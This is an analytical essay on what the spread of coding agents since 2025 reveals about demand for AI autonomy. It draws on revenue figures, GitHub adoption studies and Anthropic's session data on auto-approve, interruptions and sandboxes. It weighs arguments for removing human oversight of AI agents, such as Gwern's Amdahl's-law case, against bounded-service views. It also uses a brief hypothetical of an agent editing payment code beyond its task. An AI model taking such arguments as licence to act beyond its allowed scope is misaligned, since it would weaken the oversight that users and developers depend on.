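# What the rapid adoption of coding agents since 2025 shows about demand for AI autonomy

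## What would count as demand for AI autonomy

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and checks the results over many steps to complete a software task. The best-known products are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor's agent and the agent in GitHub Copilot. Coding agents became a product category in the first half of 2025 and spread quickly. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of them in 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted one by February 2026.

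This growth bears on an older dispute in AI strategy over whether deliberately restricted AI systems can compete with systems that act freely. If companies are paying for AI that acts with few limits, restricted AI will be hard to sell. But a company that buys a coding agent may want something narrower: to hand over a whole task, keep the agent inside a boundary and check what comes back. Sales figures look much the same in either case, so it helps to decide in advance what evidence would distinguish the two.

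### One bug, handled three ways

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for shipping, and a developer has to fix the bug. With autocomplete, she still does most of the work. She reads the bug report, finds the faulty function and starts typing a correction. The AI suggests the next lines of code, she accepts or rejects them, and she runs the tests herself.

With a supervised agent, the developer describes the bug and the software takes over the steps in between. Robbes and colleagues explain that the software runs in a simple loop. The program sends her description to a large language model, an AI that produces text and code, and scans the reply for "tool calls", which are instructions to read a file, change it or run a command. It carries these out, adds the results to the session record and sends the record back to the model. The loop ends when the model's output marks the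 task as complete. Before a sensitive tool call, the program can show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve that one action. The developer might approve a search of the payment code, an edit and a test run, but refuse a command that installs a new package. She can also switch on auto-approve, which lets actions run without prompts.

A cloud agent works on a remote machine while she does something else. She assigns it the bug report and later finds a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that someone can review. Nobody approves the individual commands, but the agent can touch only what its machine can reach, and the shop's code doesn't change until a person merges the fix.

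### Five dimensions of autonomy

It is hard to say whether the cloud agent has more autonomy than the supervised agent on auto-approve, because "autonomy" covers several things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), the best-known attempt to put agents on a single scale, defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. It ranks agents by the role left to the user. An operator plans and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the planning and the work, and a consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent hits an obstacle or a consequential action, and an observer can only watch and press an emergency off-switch.

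Autocomplete fits the operator role well. A cloud agent is harder to place, because the developer is close to an observer while it works and an approver, with a veto over everything it made, once it has finished. Developers also seem to find the roles difficult. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) piloted the five roles for a survey of coding-agent users, but replaced them with a plain five-point scale after participants struggled to interpret the options.

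For the purpose of reading the market, five dimensions are more useful than five levels:

- **The size of the task.** A developer can hand over one line, one bug, or a goal as broad as "reduce complaints about checkout".
- **Approval of actions during the work.** The user may approve every command, only the risky ones, or none. Some products also offer an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place.
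- **The sandbox.** This is a technical boundary on the files, network and systems that the agent can reach.
- **Review of the result.** Someone may read the changes closely before merging them, glance at them, or merge them unread.
- **Reversibility.** Developers can easily undo an edit to code under version control. They may have no way to undo the deletion of a live customer database.

A product can give an agent a lot of freedom on one dimension and little on another. Feng and colleagues make a related distinction between autonomy and agency, by which they mean the capacity to act that an agent gets from its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has much autonomy and little agency. The cloud agent in the shop example has a fairly large task and needs no approvals, but it works in a sandbox, and its work is reviewed and easy to undo. An agent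 on auto-approve with the password to the live database may have a much smaller task but could do far more harm.

Users can also supervise one part of an agent's work closely and another part loosely. Among the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference well within chance. Many of the careful reviewers would therefore appear to favor or oppose unsupervised AI depending on which habit was measured. The answers are self-reports from 203 volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, but they are reason enough not to measure demand for autonomy by one setting alone.

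### Three readings of the boom

On the open-ended reading, buyers want an agent that acts on broad goals, with few limits on what it can access or change and little human checking during or after the work. They put up with sandboxes and reviews because today's agents still make mistakes, and they will drop both as the agents improve.

On the bounded reading, buyers want bounded delegation, in which they hand over a whole task within set limits and a person checks the plan, the result or both. They value the limits themselves and would accept a higher price or slower work to keep them.

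On the output reading, buyers just want working software, quickly and cheaply, and have no settled view about autonomy. They will use an unsupervised agent if it delivers more, and will review its work carefully if that saves them a week of repairs.

Under all three readings, buyers move from autocomplete to agents because they want to hand over bigger tasks. The readings differ on the other four dimensions. Each will fit some buyers, and a bank may differ from a student with a weekend project, so the practical question is which reading describes most of the spending.

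### The dispute behind the question

The case for expecting open-ended autonomy is economic, and Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes it at length. A "tool AI" only computes and advises, and people approve and carry out every action. An "agent AI" acts by itself. The essay's main economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If humans account for a share *h* of the total time a process takes, the process can become at most 1/*h* times as fast, however much everything else speeds up. As the AI improves, the human share of the time grows. A trading system in which human oversight causes half the delay can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

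Gwern adds that human checking also loses its value. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, human judgement once won games, but Gwern says that from about 2007 the human partners' mistakes increasingly decided them. Gwern concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about correlated failures may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure to adopt them will remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says more bluntly that AI companies try to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

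This argument is strong, but it does not apply equally to all five dimensions. In an invented example, an agent needs 20 minutes of computing to fix the shipping bug and shows ten permission prompts, each of which waits two minutes for the developer. The job takes 40 minutes, half of it spent waiting, and no improvement in the model can bring it below 20. Replacing the prompts with a single ten-minute review at the end would lower that minimum to ten minutes and free the developer to do other work while the agent runs. A sandbox may add only seconds, at least until the task needs something outside it. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong argument against approving each action, a weaker one against reviewing results, and hardly an argument at all against a sandbox. Review could still become the bottleneck once agents produce more code than people can read, and Gwern's argument would then apply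 fully to review as well.

Drexler (2019) takes the other side in *Reframing Superintelligence*, arguing that AI creates value by delivering services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that economic competition does not in itself call for agents with open-ended, self-directed goals. LessWrong's glossary entry *AI Services (CAIS)* describes a service as an AI system that performs a given task within limits on its time, its resources and what it delivers. Drexler agrees with Gwern about speed. Where fast response matters, as in financial trading or missile guidance, he expects people to hand "tactical" decisions to AI. He expects people to keep strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and allow more time, because a system able to make excellent decisions could equally suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. He also grants that someone will probably build general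 autonomous agents anyway unless others actively prevent it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with stated uncertainty, but would have no goals and take no actions of its own. They suggested using it, among other ways, as a guardrail that checks the actions of agents. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that firms have business reasons to keep AI under control, because a poorly controlled system puts the company that deploys it at risk.

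The coding boom has already shown demand for agents as Gwern defines them, because developers who had autocomplete, a tool in the strict sense, adopted systems that act. This weakens any plan that relies on buyers being content with advice, so a Scientist AI may be easier to sell as a checker inside other products than as a replacement for them. The boom is consistent with Drexler's model, which has room for task-focused agents, since fixing one bug and handing back a pull request is a very clear case of a bounded service. Whether agents will stay within such bounds is still in dispute. If approving a shell command counts as a tactical decision, and choosing what to build and what to merge as closer to a strategic one, Drexler's argument implies that people will stop approving commands but keep making those choices. Gwern's argument implies that people will later hand over the choices too.

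### Why growth alone cannot decide

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows how little sales can tell us here. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence on one reading ÷ probability of the evidence on the other)

To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the open-ended and bounded readings are equally likely at first. Suppose also that rapid growth to billions of dollars in revenue had a 90% chance if the open-ended reading is right and an 85% chance if the bounded reading is right. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06, so seeing that growth raises the probability of the open-ended reading from 50% to only about 51%.

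Suppose someone finds that most users stay inside a sandbox they could leave with one click. Say the finding has a 60% chance if the bounded reading is true and a 20% chance if the open-ended one is. It is then three times as likely under the bounded reading, so it raises that reading's probability from 50% to 75%. A second finding of equal strength would raise it to 90%, provided the two are independent. They are not independent if one company copied the other's settings. The same finding does little to separate the bounded reading from the output reading, because people who care only about output would also stay in a sandbox that has no downside for them. If the chance of that is 50%, the ratio is only 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 1.2. To tell those two readings apart, one has to find buyers who give something up for the sake of control.

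### What choices reveal, and what distorts them

Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for the preferences people show through their choices rather than the ones they state. Inferring preferences this way works best when the chooser knows the options, can pick any of them and pays the real price. Buyers of coding agents often meet none of these conditions.

Defaults are the most obvious problem, because people tend to keep the setting they start with. An employer who enrols staff in a pension plan automatically will usually end up with more members than one who asks them to sign up, even when the options are identical. Similarly, a developer who runs an agent in a sandbox may never have opened the settings page. Keeping a default is therefore weak evidence of a preference, while changing it is much stronger evidence. Many developers do choose something other than the default. Only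 27% of the respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey said that they usually used the default AI model in their tool.

Users can choose only among the arrangements that companies offer. Feng and colleagues stress that autonomy is a design decision, which a company can make separately from how capable the agent is. Wu and colleagues note that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project. A developer who wants an agent to run tests freely but ask before deleting anything may therefore have to allow both without approval or neither.

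Bundling also hides preferences. When a company gets a coding agent as part of a subscription it already pays for, the sale is no evidence of demand for the agent, let alone for its autonomy. The person who pays is often not the person who uses it, either, and usage shows up as demand even when the user is pressured into it. One developer in the same survey complained that agents added more work than they saved, and said, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it."

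Prices can also distort usage as a measure of demand. If a vendor charges a flat monthly fee that does not cover its computing costs, a long unattended run costs the user nothing extra, and users will start more of them than they would at full price. The additional runs may reflect demand for free computing rather than for autonomy. A cheap review feature can also inflate the apparent demand for oversight.

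### Four tests

Four questions get around at least some of these problems. The table gives the answer that each reading would lead one to expect.

| Test | Open-ended reading | Bounded reading | Output reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do users leave the boundary when a bounded mode interrupts them little? | Many do | Few do | Few do, until it blocks a task |
| Does control disappear, or move to plans and results? | It disappears | It moves | It survives where it saves rework |
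| Do products with compulsory review lose buyers, other things equal? | Yes | No, and some buyers prefer them | Only if review slows delivery |
| Do buyers tighten limits after damage? | Little or briefly | Yes, and they keep them tight | If the damage costs more than the limits |

A user who turns off a mode that prompts her fifty times an hour may only want to stop the prompts and have no objection to the mode's limits on the agent. Turning the mode off shows that she wants the agent to have more freedom only if the mode enforces those limits without interrupting her.

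Asking where control goes helps avoid a similar mistake, which is to take a fall in approvals alone as evidence that users are giving up control. If the same users now edit the agent's plan beforehand and read its changes afterwards, they have kept control and moved it to stages where, by the arithmetic above, it takes less time.

Compulsory review is the test most likely to separate the bounded reading from the output reading, because review takes time that a buyer could have saved. It is also the hardest test to run, since products with different rules usually also differ in their models, prices and sales channels.

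To see how damage affects demand for autonomy, one has to look at what buyers do, since vendors often change the defaults for everyone after an incident. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review, even after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. But suffering an incident may affect people differently from knowing of one. A company that has lost a database is a better test, particularly if it keeps using the agent and one can see which permissions it removes.

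## How fast coding agents spread and what the revenue measures

The companies behind the four main products each publish different measures. Anthropic has given revenue for Claude Code but no user count, and OpenAI gives weekly users of Codex but no revenue. Cursor's revenue is known mainly from press reports, and GitHub reports how many people pay for Copilot without saying how many of them use its agent. Adding these figures up or ranking the products by them makes little sense, but each is useful for following one product over time.

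### Users and revenue of the four products

Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. Asplund's *Anthropic's ChatGPT*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, estimated the product's annualized revenue that July at $400 million, about 8% of Anthropic's total. *Meet the father of Claude*, a page by the investor Inter Capital, reports that the product passed $1 billion in November. The page is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement of 12 February 2026, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Anthropic said that Claude Code's annualized revenue was over $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of the year, which implies roughly $1.25 billion or less on 1 January. Weekly users had doubled in the same six weeks. Businesses provide more than half of the revenue, according to an Anthropic statement cited in Amplifying's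 *Claude Code*, a profile on a site that tracks coding agents.

OpenAI counted 1.6 million Codex users in early March, more than three times as many as a month before (Kahn, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, 2026). On 2 June it claimed more than 5 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*, 2026). About a fifth of them were "knowledge workers", who mostly made reports, spreadsheets, presentations and the like, so the number of people using Codex to develop software was nearer 4 million. A figure of about 10 million for July is less well documented, and it isn't comparable with the earlier two because it also includes users of another product, ChatGPT Work.

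Cursor's revenue appears to have doubled between February and June 2026, according to press reports cited in Amplifying's *Cursor*. Customers pay for a code editor with autocomplete as well as for the agent. On 16 June SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock, about 15 times its annualized revenue. The price is poor evidence of demand for the agent, because SpaceX was already supplying computing power to train Cursor's own AI models and planned to use a jointly trained model in a second coding product.

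GitHub's subscriber count is the hardest figure to connect with agents. IT Brief UK's *GitHub Copilot surges as Agent HQ targets AI ecosystem* (2026) reported that the company had more than 4.7 million paid Copilot subscribers in January 2026, up 75% in a year. That implies about 2.7 million in January 2025, and Robbes and colleagues note that Copilot only started to offer agent-like functions during 2025. Copilot therefore had more than half of its 2026 subscriber total when it was still an autocomplete and chat product. Some of the later subscribers surely came for the agent, but many others got Copilot through company-wide purchases, such as Siemens' rollout to more than 30,000 developers, and may never have opened the agent.

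| Date | Product | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Code | General release | Company statement, quoted by Willison |
| July 2025 | Claude Code | $400 million annualized revenue | Outside estimate by Asplund |
| November 2025 | Claude Code | About $1 billion annualized revenue | Investor's page, Inter Capital |
| January 2026 | GitHub Copilot | Over 4.7 million paid subscribers | Company statement, via IT Brief UK |
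| February 2026 | Cursor | About $2 billion annualized revenue | Press report, via Amplifying |
| 12 February 2026 | Claude Code | Over $2.5 billion run-rate revenue | Company statement, quoted by Willison |
| March 2026 | Codex | Over 1.6 million weekly users | Company statement, via Kahn |
| 2 June 2026 | Codex | Over 5 million weekly users | Company statement, OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Cursor | About $4 billion annualized revenue | Press report, via Amplifying |

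Surprisingly few new figures on adoption or revenue came out in the second half of 2026. Amplifying's December market review still used the January subscriber count for Copilot and the $4 billion figure for Cursor. Anthropic disclosed its finances that autumn in the prospectus for its stock market listing, but Amplifying points out that the company did not update Claude Code's revenue figure or disclose how many people use it.

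### What run-rate revenue leaves out

A company usually calculates run-rate revenue by multiplying its latest month's revenue by twelve, as Willison explains. Anthropic's version has two parts, according to an unnamed source of Reuters Breakingviews whom Willison quotes:

run-rate = 13 × (usage-based sales of the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription revenue)

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, so the result is what a company would bring in over a year if revenue stayed at the level of the latest four weeks. A fast-growing company will have earned far less than that over the past year. If revenue grows by the same percentage each month and ends the year at ten times its level a year before, the year's total is only about 43% of the final run-rate. Anthropic's accounts show a gap of about this size. Its run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's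 IPO* gives the company's 2025 revenue as $4.59 billion, or 51% of that.

Despite the gap, the run-rates are consistent with quarterly revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion annualized. That falls between the $65 billion run-rate that Bloomberg reported for the end of July and the roughly $81 billion run-rate for 31 October that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites from a filing with the US securities regulator.

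Press reports of run-rates deserve more caution. In September the New York Times, citing people familiar with Anthropic's finances, reported a run-rate figure of more than $100 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s annualised revenue tops $100 billion ahead of possible November IPO* presented this as the current pace, while Gulf News' *Anthropic races towards $100 billion revenue pace as potential November IPO approaches* presented it as the pace expected by the end of the year. Since the company reported $81 billion more than a month later, only the second reading can be right. Financial Express also warns that AI companies calculate run-rates in different ways, and that Anthropic's sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft make comparison with OpenAI even harder.

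Even an accurate run-rate doesn't show whether the spending will last. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes describes Anthropic's revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Most of it comes from businesses that pay by use and can cut back next month. A run-rate can also include accidental spending, which isn't evidence of demand. Willison repeats an anonymous story from the news site Axios about a company that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no usage limits on its employees' Claude licences. If the story is true, one customer's oversight would have added about $6 billion to the run-rate.

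More spending doesn't always mean that customers are handing over more work, either. Customers who pay by use pay for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and an agent that reads forty files before fixing a bug uses more tokens than one that reads four. Weekly token use at Codex rose fivefold while the number of users somewhat more than tripled, Kahn reported, so the average user's token use rose by as much as two-thirds. Part of that increase will be from bigger tasks and part from more steps per task. Some revenue also has nothing to do with ordinary demand. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and says that these customers probably include other AI labs training their models on Claude's answers.

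Run-rate revenue also leaves out costs, so it can't show how much selling below cost inflated demand. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, much more than its revenue. Much of that loss may have come from developing new models, so it doesn't prove that the company sold Claude Code at a loss. But it makes the growth of 2025 weaker evidence that customers would pay full price. The growth of 2026 is better evidence because, according to Understanding AI, Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter, in which its revenue more than doubled.

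### Why company revenue is not agent revenue

Anthropic's total revenue is an unreliable measure of demand for agents, even though news reports often attribute the company's growth to Claude Code. The company's run-rate and Claude Code's can be compared on only one day, 12 February 2026. Anthropic's total was then $14 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation*, so Claude Code accounted for about 18% of it. The same share of the October run-rate would be between $14 billion and $15 billion. But the share had more than doubled in the seven months before February, if Asplund's estimate for July was right, and nobody outside the company knows how it changed afterwards.

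Claude Code's revenue also understates what Anthropic earns from coding agents, because the company sells its models to makers of rival agents. Amplifying cites a report that Cursor at one point provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. When a developer pays Cursor and Cursor pays Anthropic for the model, both companies book the money as revenue, so adding their revenues to estimate the market's size counts part of it twice.

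Spending also doesn't represent the typical user. Among Anthropic's business customers in the third quarter of 2026, the top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much as the average user who did not use Claude Code, according to Amplifying's report on the company's prospectus. This is an odd comparison because it sets the heaviest users of one product against the average user of others, but it suggests that a small group of very heavy users accounts for a lot of the spending. Those users may want different things from an agent than most developers do.

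Growth may also be slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose by 147% from the first to the second quarter of 2026 and by 45% from the second to the third. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is close to saturation. One slower quarter is weak evidence of that, though, and 45% growth in three months is still very fast.

### Traces of agents in public code

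Revenue figures include work on private code, which outsiders can't see. Anyone can inspect public code on GitHub, but nobody can tell from it what its developers paid for coding agents, and it may not resemble the code that companies keep private.

The adoption studies by Robbes and colleagues rely on the traces that agents leave. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these traces. Developers often keep a file of instructions for the agent next to the code, under a name such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Many agents sign commits (saved sets of changes) as co-author. Others open pull requests from branches (working copies of the code) whose names begin with "codex/" or "copilot/". A project counts as an adopter if it has at least one such trace.

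The researchers looked only at projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, and left out copies of other projects. To test the method, two of them checked samples of about 400 each of files, commits and pull requests. They found clear errors in at most 2% of any sample. They also found some borderline cases, such as files with instructions for agents on how to review code rather than write it.

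Robbes and colleagues estimated that 15% to 20% of projects had adopted a coding agent by about October 2025. Their estimate was 22% to 29% for February 2026, and 26% to 33% when they repeated the analysis in early April. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same analysis for projects created after 29 August 2025, of which 72% to 76% had adopted an agent.

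Each estimate is a range because some agents leave no trace. Of the 12,794 newer projects, 7,680 had agent files or a setting that mentioned them. Another 1,510 had no such files but did have agent commits or pull requests, so the low estimate is 9,190 projects, or 72%. The high estimate adds projects that used agents but had neither kind of trace. Only 73% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. If the same share holds for adopters without files, the 1,510 stand for about 2,062, and the total rises to 76%. The true share could be higher or lower, since the researchers can't observe whether people who hide one kind of trace also hide the other.

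The result for new projects probably overstates how common agents are in all new software. To be included, a project had to reach 100 commits within about seven months, which is easier with an agent, as Robbes and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the projects were themselves tools for AI agents, whose developers are the people most likely to use one. One developer also created more projects with agent traces in this period than Microsoft did.

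Hidden use, on the other hand, makes measured adoption too low. Users can easily turn off the signature that Claude Code adds to commits, and some other agents don't sign at all. Commits that appeared to be entirely human added a median of 10 lines in older projects but 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly wrote so much more and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits.

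The older projects are better evidence of how broadly agents have spread, because their authors started them before agents were common. Agent files appeared in 29% of the youngest tenth of these projects and 11% of the oldest tenth, which were about eleven years old or more. They were more common in projects with many contributors. Among established companies, agent files appeared in 31% of Microsoft's older projects, 17% of Amazon's and 11% of Google's.

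Adoption in this sense can be shallow, however. The researchers found no agent commits in nearly a third of the older projects with agent files. Agents contributed to more than 20% of commits in only about a fifth of the older projects, compared with 41% of the new ones.

### The share of new pull requests

Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), published in December, measures agents' share of new work rather than of projects. In a sample of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub, 17.8% carried an agent's mark, and 16.9% carried Claude Code's. In a separate count of all public pull requests in 32 programming languages in October, the share was 30.1%. The two counts cover different work and different weeks, but the gap is wide enough that "between a sixth and a third" is a safer estimate than either figure.

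There are other signs that the marks are unreliable. In Amplifying's own weekly counts for late November, Codex opened 286,000 marked pull requests and Claude Code opened 1.9 million. At that ratio, Codex alone should make up about 2.5% of the sample, but all agents other than Claude Code together make up only 0.9%. Codex also leaves no public mark when developers run it from the command line, and most work done in Cursor's editor appears under the developer's own name. The December shares are therefore probably too low overall and too favorable to Claude Code, whose signature is on by default.

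Trends in these counts are also unreliable. The weekly pull requests counted for GitHub's Copilot agent fell 99% within four weeks, to 170, and those for Google's agent Jules fell to nine. A change in how the agents label their work seems more likely than two large companies' agents almost vanishing in the same month, although Amplifying considers Copilot's decline real because it counts pull requests from the agent's own account. Amplifying had already lost its signal for Codex in November 2025, and that product briefly seemed to have disappeared.

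Claude Code's rise looks too steep to come from growth in use alone. Pull requests marked as its work rose about a hundredfold, from 18,800 a week in December 2025 to 1.9 million in late November 2026, while Anthropic's total run-rate revenue grew about ninefold. Customers may have been getting more pull requests for their money, or a larger share of Claude Code's pull requests may have been marked.

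### Bigger tasks, unknown permissions

Despite their faults, these sources consistently show that developers took up coding agents within about a year, that businesses pay billions of dollars for them, and that use extends well beyond new companies and hobby projects. The GitHub data also contain some direct evidence of delegation. In the older projects, the median commit made with an agent added 30 lines, compared with 10 for a human commit, and when Robbes and colleagues read a sample of agent commits, they found mostly new features and bug fixes. The market has clearly moved toward giving agents larger tasks, and task size is the first of the five dimensions of autonomy.

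The same numbers provide little evidence about the other four. The developer with the shipping bug counts as one weekly user whether she approves each command or switches on auto-approve. Her commit carries the same signature either way, and the bill depends on how many tokens the agent used. Her employer might pay more because the agent works unattended for long stretches, or equally because it first writes a plan for her to correct.

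Some of the missing information is in the files that the researchers counted. Robbes and colleagues point out that certain configuration files list which actions an agent may take alone, which need a developer's approval and which are forbidden, so one could compare projects that give agents much freedom with projects that give them little. The adoption estimates are based only on whether such a file exists. The permissions in a file are also only an upper limit on what a user lets the agent do in practice. Measuring what users actually let agents do requires session records, which the vendors hold.

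## How much freedom Claude Code users gave it

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, analyzes millions of interactions between people and agents, drawing on the company's records of Claude Code sessions. It examines how much autonomy users grant, how that changes with experience and how risky the agents' actions are.

### What Anthropic measured

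The records come from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a whole session, so it can see how long the agent worked, whether the user had switched on auto-approve and when the user interrupted. The API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude, covers a much wider range of agents, but Anthropic can analyze only single tool calls there because it can't reliably link separate requests into one session. Privacy rules also kept the researchers from reading the underlying records. Claude made the judgements that some figures depend on, such as whether a task was complex, and the researchers checked its answers against internal data where they could.

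For Claude Code, the main unit is the turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question or the user interrupts. The developer with the shipping bug may get the whole job done in one turn if she writes "find the bug and fix it", but it takes three shorter turns if she asks for the cause, then a proposed fix, then the edit. Permission prompts aren't listed as ending a turn, so a long turn may still include several approvals.

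Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Faster models shorten turns without changing what the user has delegated, and so do subagents, additional agents that work on parts of a task at the same time. More ambitious tasks lengthen turns, and the users also change from month to month. Anthropic can measure only the net effect of these factors.

### Short turns and a growing tail

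The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the months before publication. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic guesses that the influx of new users early in the year changed the mix of users, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

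Only one turn in a thousand lasts 45 minutes, but that is as long as sixty median turns. The longest turns therefore account for a larger share of the computing, and probably of the spending, than of the total number of turns.

Two other sets of records show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions were from Claude Code. Between January and September 2026, the median Claude Code turn in this data lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes in spring 2026 for clients of Jellyfish, which sells analytics for engineering teams. However, its formula adds a minute to every run, so the median could not have been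 lower than one minute.

An agent can run for a long time without doing much work. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had run for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. Another checked something every ten minutes and produced no output. Waiting could also account for some of the growth in Anthropic's longest turns.

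### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so these users had to turn auto-approve on themselves. By June 2026, a quarter of all interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

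The people at the far end of this curve are unusually heavy users. The February data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who dislike an agent rarely use it that much, so some of the rise may come from cautious users dropping out rather than from individual users becoming more trusting. Even in this group, more than half of the sessions involved some manual approval.

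Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. This is consistent with the rise in auto-approve, because the setting changes how developers stop an action. Suppose Claude wants to rewrite the shop's payment code when only the shipping function needs a change. A developer who approves each action can refuse the edit when the prompt appears. On auto-approve, she can stop it only by interrupting.

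Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but the auto-approval and interruption rates are separate averages, so they don't show that the same people do both. Some users might auto-approve everything and never check the work, while others still approve each action and interrupt more often as they take on harder tasks. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible reason for the rise in interruptions.

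Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% happened because users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% because users already had enough help to continue alone.

In the open-source logs, users seem to exercise most of their control after a turn has ended. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something didn't work. They pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the code. The 46% is about ten times the interruption rate, but it is approximate. A small AI model labeled the messages, and it agreed with human labels on whether a message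 was pushback in only 79% of test cases.

Some turns are short because Claude stops to ask a question, not because the user is cautious. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of such stops. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude asked questions less often than users interrupted it, in only about 3% of turns. They counted uses of a dedicated question tool, so they may have missed questions that Claude wrote in ordinary text. If Anthropic's count is more accurate, some of the limit that users appear to place on Claude's autonomy comes from how Anthropic trains it.

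### Agents that other companies build

Companies that build on the API decide what their agents may do, so their choices should be less affected by Claude Code's defaults. In a random sample of 998,481 API tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, like sending an email to a customer.

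The 73% could be too high or too low. In the researchers' checks, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But Anthropic can't see what happens after the output leaves the API, so an agent that seems to answer customers alone may be writing drafts that an employee reads before sending.

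Customers may not have chosen all of the safeguards themselves, either. Claude Code made up a large share of the API traffic that Anthropic (2026) sampled for its economic index in March. If it made up a similar share of the calls in the autonomy study, some of the safeguards counted in the 80% are again Claude Code's defaults.

Irreversible actions account for about 8,000 calls in the sample, and they are almost certainly spread unevenly. An agent that sends emails takes many more of them than one that edits code under version control. The low average may therefore reflect the kind of work people give to agents more than how careful people are. A low rate per call can also mean a high rate per job. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls per job would take at least one in 55% of its jobs.

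Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. These shares count actions rather than agents or customers. Coding agents make many calls per job because they repeatedly read, edit and test code. If a coding job took ten times as many calls as other jobs, coding would account for half of the calls but only one in eleven jobs. Anthropic describes a similar problem in its economic index, which counts Claude Code's smaller API calls as separate tasks.

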